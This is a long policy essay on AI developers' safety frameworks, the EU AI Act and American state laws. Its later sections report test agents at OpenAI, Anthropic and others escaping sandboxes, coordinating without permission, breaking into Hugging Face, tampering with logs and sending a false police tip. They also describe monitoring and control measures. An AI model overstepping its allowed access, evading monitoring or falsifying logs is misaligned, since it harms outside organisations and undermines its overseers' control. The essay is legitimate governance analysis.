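On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised in its White House commitments to publish such reports for significant new models. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it left out too much for them to judge the tests.

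Google's explanation has some merit, since trial releases can help a company find problems. But anyone could use this experimental model, and its users faced the same risks whatever Google called it. Under the current framework, which is somewhat tighter, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, except in low-risk cases such as a release to a small group of trusted testers. This provision doesn't say when the public will see the results.

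OpenAI went further on 14 April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 to software developers with no safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The company had a point, since it already offered stronger models and a full report on every minor product would be wasteful, but it alone had decided which models counted as frontier models. On 15 April, it published the Preparedness Framework that is still in use.

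Neither case shows that a dangerous model reached the public. Both companies kept to their release dates and put their models in a category, "experimental" or "not frontier", that the promise did not cover. Publishing a report demands much less of a company than pausing does, so these cases are a poor sign for the promise to pause. The companies got some bad press, and in August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its word.

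### After Anthropic dropped its pause

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would follow Anthropic's February 2026 retreat, and Meta is the clearest case. Under its earlier framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold. On 8 April, six weeks after Anthropic's revision, Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta also made the framework more demanding in other ways. It now covers loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It also commits Meta to reporting on the risks of each major release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first report, on its Muse Spark model, along with the new framework. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Index.

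xAI weakened its text in a different way. In December 2025 xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model: it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test that pressures models to be dishonest. The second condition was hardly strict. xAI (2026) dropped both in its framework of 30 June and now requires only that risks be "acceptable". The new version covers more kinds of risk and borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it gives outsiders less to check. The Index could not take this into account, as its evidence ended four weeks earlier.

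Google DeepMind's April update to its *Frontier Safety Framework* is harder to classify. The GovAI reviewer considered it an improvement overall, mainly because it added earlier warning levels and stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. The update also added an explicit test for deciding when the risk from a misaligned model is acceptable. But the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments of earlier versions.

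OpenAI made its main retreat before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Some experts welcomed the framework's 2025 revision for its clearer categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the structure was more sensible, but found that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

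In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It did not loosen the first document in doing so, and says that document "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Williams and Freund were therefore partly right. Meta and xAI weakened important promises within about four months of Anthropic's revision. One of the Index's experts blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", but the timing doesn't prove that. Meta had probably begun its much longer new text before February, and OpenAI had adopted a competitor clause ten months earlier. All four companies were more likely responding to the same competition, in which case their retreats are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

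Microsoft moved in the other direction, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) resembles the others, and the company expects to revise it significantly. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Unlike a pause commitment, the code sets priorities for the models rather than the company. A model that accepts shutdown makes it easier for Microsoft to stop, but people at Microsoft must still decide to do so.

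### Adoption and restraint

The spread of frameworks is evidence that developers are not indifferent to safety, especially at Meta, which Yudkowsky used in item 4 as his example of a disdainful developer. By 2026, after a change of leadership, Meta was publishing thresholds for losing control of its own models. Mistral now fits his description better, but it is a much weaker competitor than Meta.

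However, most of the companies behind the twelve frameworks had signed the same pledge with the same deadline, so the frameworks are not twelve separate signs of concern. Laws in California and the European Union have since given the largest developers another reason to keep a framework.

There is much less evidence of restraint. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, as Anthropic did in 2025, and this caution brings extra safeguards. But the Index's summary of each company's progress lists tests, reports and new policies, and no model that a company delayed or cancelled because of its framework. The frameworks, like Anthropic's, seem to have made moderately expensive safeguards normal at the leading companies. The promise to stop is less well established. Twenty companies made it in some form at Seoul or soon after, but Meta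 was able to remove it from its framework two years later without asking the other signatories or facing a penalty.

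## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, gives legal force to promises similar to the Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforces. It applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that break the rules and can take their models off the EU market. If rivals can't hold back by agreement, the usual remedy is a rule that binds all of them, so the Act is one of the more important tests of Yudkowsky's item 4.

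### From first draft to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, and had no rules for models that can do many tasks. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the later addition of such rules to the rapid spread of generative AI. The European Parliament added rules for these models to its version of the text in June 2023.

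In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

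The attempt mostly failed. On 8 December 2023 Parliament and the member states agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Some details may have reassured the three governments, since the heavier duties cover only a few companies and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. But in February 2024 all 27 governments, including his, approved the text.

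Item 4 suggests that governments will shield their own companies from restraint, and the EU's three largest economies tried to. They lost because they had to negotiate with a parliament and 24 other governments, most of which had no such company to protect.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a company plans to train a language model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. These figures are invented but realistic. Together the chips do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ over the run.

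According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The imagined model passes that threshold after about three and a half hours of training. After about two weeks it passes 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to warrant the Act's heaviest duties.

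| Step | What the company must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will | 2 August 2025 |
| Documentation | Keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Risk assessment | Look for possible large-scale harms, including by testing the model | 2 August 2025 |
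| Safeguards | Reduce those risks and protect the model against theft and attack | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | 2 August 2025 |
| Investigation | Hand over documents, give the AI Office access to the model and carry out its orders | 2 August 2026 |
| Fines | Pay up to €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

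The company knows from its plans that the model will pass the threshold, so the two weeks for notification may start before training does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of that part of the law, the company can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider how autonomously the model acts and which tools it can use.

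The power to designate matters because computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was well above it two years ago. The threshold is also getting easier to reach. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros, which is little for a leading developer, and the same money will buy more computing each year. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

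If the AI Office suspects a breach, it can ask for documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrective measures and finally impose a fine. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers and dates them all to August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The office can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, the office may demand further safeguards when it has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

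The company doesn't need permission at any step. It can train the model, judge the risks itself and release the model when it chooses. The AI Office can intervene if it finds that the company judged the risks poorly. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The law describes the duties in a few general sentences. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter only for models with systemic risk.

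Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company writes a safety framework and shows it to the AI Office. It also sends the office a report on each systemic-risk model, covering the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. It must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Much of this resembles what the leading developers were already doing under their own frameworks, but a company that neglects it is now accountable to a regulator.

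The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks for every such model: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having one's goals changed among the possible sources of loss of control. The technical part of Yudkowsky's list is mostly about these dangers. In June 2022 he could reasonably have thought it absurd that within three years a law would require companies to look for them.

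The chapter is less demanding about what should happen next, because signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory may continue to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria. A company with lax criteria could therefore find a worrying model acceptable and still comply with the Code, unless the AI Office objected to the criteria.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Future of Life Institute could find no safety framework from Mistral in mid-2026, but the Code does not always require publication, so the AI Office may have one the public has never seen. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation.

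Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has all the duties in the table, but it must demonstrate by other means that it meets them, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information. The main difference between the Code and the commitments made at Seoul is that companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties.

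### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties by two years. That November the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start.

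High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses and are separate from systemic-risk models. The Omnibus delayed the rules for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高.

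The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It put the AI Office in sole charge of supervising products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. An OpenAI product built on an OpenAI model, for example, now has one supervisor instead of potentially 27.

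The amendments left the duties for systemic-risk models largely unchanged. The Commission's annotated copy of the law marks every amendment and shows none in Article 51, which defines these models. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* found the Act's core requirements unchanged, and the AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models on the originally scheduled date.

The delay is therefore weaker evidence of retreat than it first appears. None of the eleven sociological lethalities concerns recruitment software or toys. Legislators had the Act open for amendment for eight months, while industry and the US government pressed for less regulation, and did not change the part that deals with loss of control. This may be partly because that part affects few European companies. Still, they postponed a large section of the law before anyone had tried to enforce it, and they could postpone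 the rules for models too if those become burdensome.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began enforcement with few staff. According to Soares, it had 145 in July 2026, including 38 in the unit that oversees the safety of the most advanced models and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. Britain's institute, which has no power to issue orders, employs more than 100 technical staff. The Commission wants 38 more people for the office, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimated that supervision would probably need more than 150 people, and attributed slow recruitment largely to rigid EU salaries that compete poorly with the industry's.

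Senior posts were hard to fill too. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who had worked on telecommunications policy and roaming charges. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the job was still vacant some time later. By August 2026, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had the job, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model, had first met only shortly before that.

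Even so, the office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported.

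In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as adding that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can do little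 about incidents that a company has not noticed.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office also asked how the companies had changed their practices since, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It had not yet fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered any such model off the market.

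Formal proceedings would be legally difficult because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. A Commission official argued that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* noted that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

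For Yudkowsky, the exemption is a serious weakness. He expects the fatal mistake to come when a company first runs a sufficiently powerful system, which could happen in a laboratory months before any customer sees the system. If the official is right, the law would not apply until after the system had escaped. The gap is narrower for companies that follow the Code, which must also assess risks during development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can also cover a model used only inside a company, for instance if that use is essential to a service the company sells.

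### Too heavy or too weak

Those who think the Act is too heavy worry that Europe will lose a technology it already mostly imports. Macron made this complaint, and the forty companies wanted their pause for similar reasons. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, he warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

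The economic complaint is much stronger against the rules for high-risk systems, which affect thousands of ordinary businesses, than against the rules for systemic-risk models. In 2024 the Commission counted a handful of companies developing such models. The leading ones already had safety frameworks, tested their models and published reports, so the extra expense is unlikely to decide whether they do well in Europe. The risk of American retaliation is harder to dismiss, and it falls on European exporters outside the AI industry.

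Critics on the other side mostly want the Commission to enforce the existing law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. In November, three research and campaign groups, joined by two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on computing power and test results, and to go as far as fines and removal from the market where necessary.

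This second criticism is more convincing. A unit of 38 people can read what companies send it, but it can hardly repeat the tests for every leading model when new ones appear every few months. Some of the critics also disagree about what the unit should focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned the Commission against focusing its enforcement only on cybersecurity and loss of control.

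Virkkunen recognizes the competitive pressure. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she warned that some companies might release products without sufficient testing. She suspected that talk of human extinction might be partly marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though the Act contains no rule that simple.

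The Act contains more than item 4 would lead one to expect. Its binding duties now apply to nearly all the leading developers, so a company that complies in Europe doesn't have to worry that a rival there can lawfully skip the same work. Removing those duties would take a new law, whereas Meta only had to publish a new document to remove its promise to stop. The Act's effect on companies' decisions is less clear. It gave OpenAI a reason to write its second framework and gave xAI much of the vocabulary for its latest one, but no developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of it. A developer can also launch elsewhere first and release in Europe later, and a pause in Europe alone would not stop the training.

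The Act has been slow to become enforceable, which is a problem if the critical systems arrive soon. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the Act and nearly 32 months after the political agreement. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a costly action in the sense used here, because it would risk a trade dispute with Washington. Stricter rules would be more costly still. In September The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate further, because of what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow.

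## American state laws and the response to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's legislature approved the first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a state official said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

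The break-ins are also evidence on whether institutions learn from failures short of catastrophe. In item 37, Yudkowsky argues that the first large failure with AGI would leave no survivors to learn from it, while Christiano thinks people can learn from smaller failures beforehand.

### What California dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to switch off any advanced model under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

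OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom himself objected, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

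That objection does not explain the law he signed, which still targets the largest models but omits the earlier bill's audits, off switch and liability for harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

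Large developers must instead publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its most useful provision may be that developers must follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they do not. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 did not prevent Meta's decision in April to drop its promise to stop.

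The first accusation under the law came within six weeks. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

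| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Revenue above which the main duties apply** | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
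| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is adopting one of the provisions California dropped, but the audits will begin more than three years after Newsom's veto.

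Congress could override all of these laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that pre-empts it. In July 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt, a clause in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, 2025), and Congress left the clause out. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. By November New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers. The state laws have so far survived the administration's opposition, though mostly because Congress could not agree to remove them.

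### How long disclosure took

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google turned out to have entered the real systems of outside organisations. The best-documented case is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives detailed dates for it.

An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, repaired the damage and let the tests resume. The people leading the response did not realise that the agents had been working together. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following week. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it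 publicly the next day.

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, but eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour that led to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The disclosure usefully prompted a rival, Anthropic, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three break-ins and disclosed them on 30 July. Meta disclosed a case about a week later, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Google confirmed a case of its own in September, The Indian Express reported.

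Other cases took longer to emerge. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". There may be many more such cases. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies.

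### Which reporting duties applied

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the deception

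On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, of the state office that receives the reports, told legislators that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law does not cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds, but the fourth is more debatable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. The state would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the findings about the logs were not published until more than two weeks after the hearing.

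By the state's account, then, California law did not require OpenAI to report the break-ins. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. The EU's AI Act did require reports, and by Virkkunen's account both companies had been making them. No American law required the companies to tell the public. Even a report under SB 53 would have been confidential, since the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

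Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress, believes the bill would have covered the hack. He has an interest in saying so, but a law with mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders a chance to examine OpenAI's test environment beforehand. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

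Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Starting in 2027, the law does require the state's technology department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. But this review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed here, so legislators would have to change it themselves.

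On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to take stronger cybersecurity measures throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought they might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had used a similar argument against state rules in 2025.

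A duty to monitor would require little extra work from OpenAI, which had already begun monitoring. The request still matters because a binding rule would keep rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the work, and would make it harder for OpenAI to stop.

### The outside investigations

In late July METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the companies' own findings. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

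Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI removed very little from the report that the investigators considered important, but it had limited what they could study. According to Fortune (2026), they were to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the period began on 26 June. Either way, the warning signs in May were outside the main period.

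The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue in July after seeing the behaviour in May, which matters more for judging whether institutions learn. Staff may also have become warier of talking to investigators, since one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how they communicated with METR.

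In September, Anthropic agreed to broader terms, giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed its employees to share confidential information. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic judged that its models had misbehaved by pursuing their task recklessly and discounting evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no attempt to hide this. Anthropic may have offered better access partly because METR's limited report on OpenAI had drawn criticism.

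### What the companies changed at a cost

Both companies interrupted work on new models, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Measure | What it cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its newest models | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Several weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
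| OpenAI extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its strongest models use tools | About 20% of the computing power it monitors | Still required at the end of August |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Some weeks without those results | Resumed with new rules for testers |
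| Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations | Less realistic tests | Announced in October |

The figures for OpenAI come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and most of the figures for Anthropic come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The companies report these costs themselves, but idle research time is expensive, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a delay that its investors would dislike. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model that had played the largest part in the break-in.

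OpenAI was responding partly to the break-ins and partly to Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in them. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed development, as its Preparedness Framework required.

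This is the clearest case so far of a safety framework delaying a model, but the delay was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, declared its safeguards sufficient, and began releasing the model two days later. At first only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. Less than four weeks had passed since the first announcement, and OpenAI itself had decided when the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the day after it described its own changes, and has not said that the break-ins delayed that model.

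Anthropic had made some of its most expensive changes before the break-ins. In February it threw away three days of training on an earlier Mythos model after noticing the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic admits that this effort missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies, where its break-ins happened.

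Some other measures were only plans when the companies announced them. OpenAI wants systems that shut down a dangerous run automatically, and plans to revise its framework to cover training as well as release. In the meantime, its staff are to pause any activity that sets off the most serious type of alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, and a coalition of 15 states had also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*,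 2026).

The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Experts estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the hack, so neither this sum nor SB 53's maximum fine would deter the company. A court order that changed how OpenAI trains its models would matter much more, and so might Bonta's demand that it give up the profits from risky practices.

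Two of the allegations bear on whether OpenAI learned from July. Bonta says the company told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. He also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped again during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to him, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. Staff would have missed their own 30-minute limit if the alarm was of the most serious type.

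No court has tested these claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. His objection has some merit, and punishing the company that disclosed the most could lead others to disclose less. But Bonta alleges, in part, that OpenAI disclosed too little.

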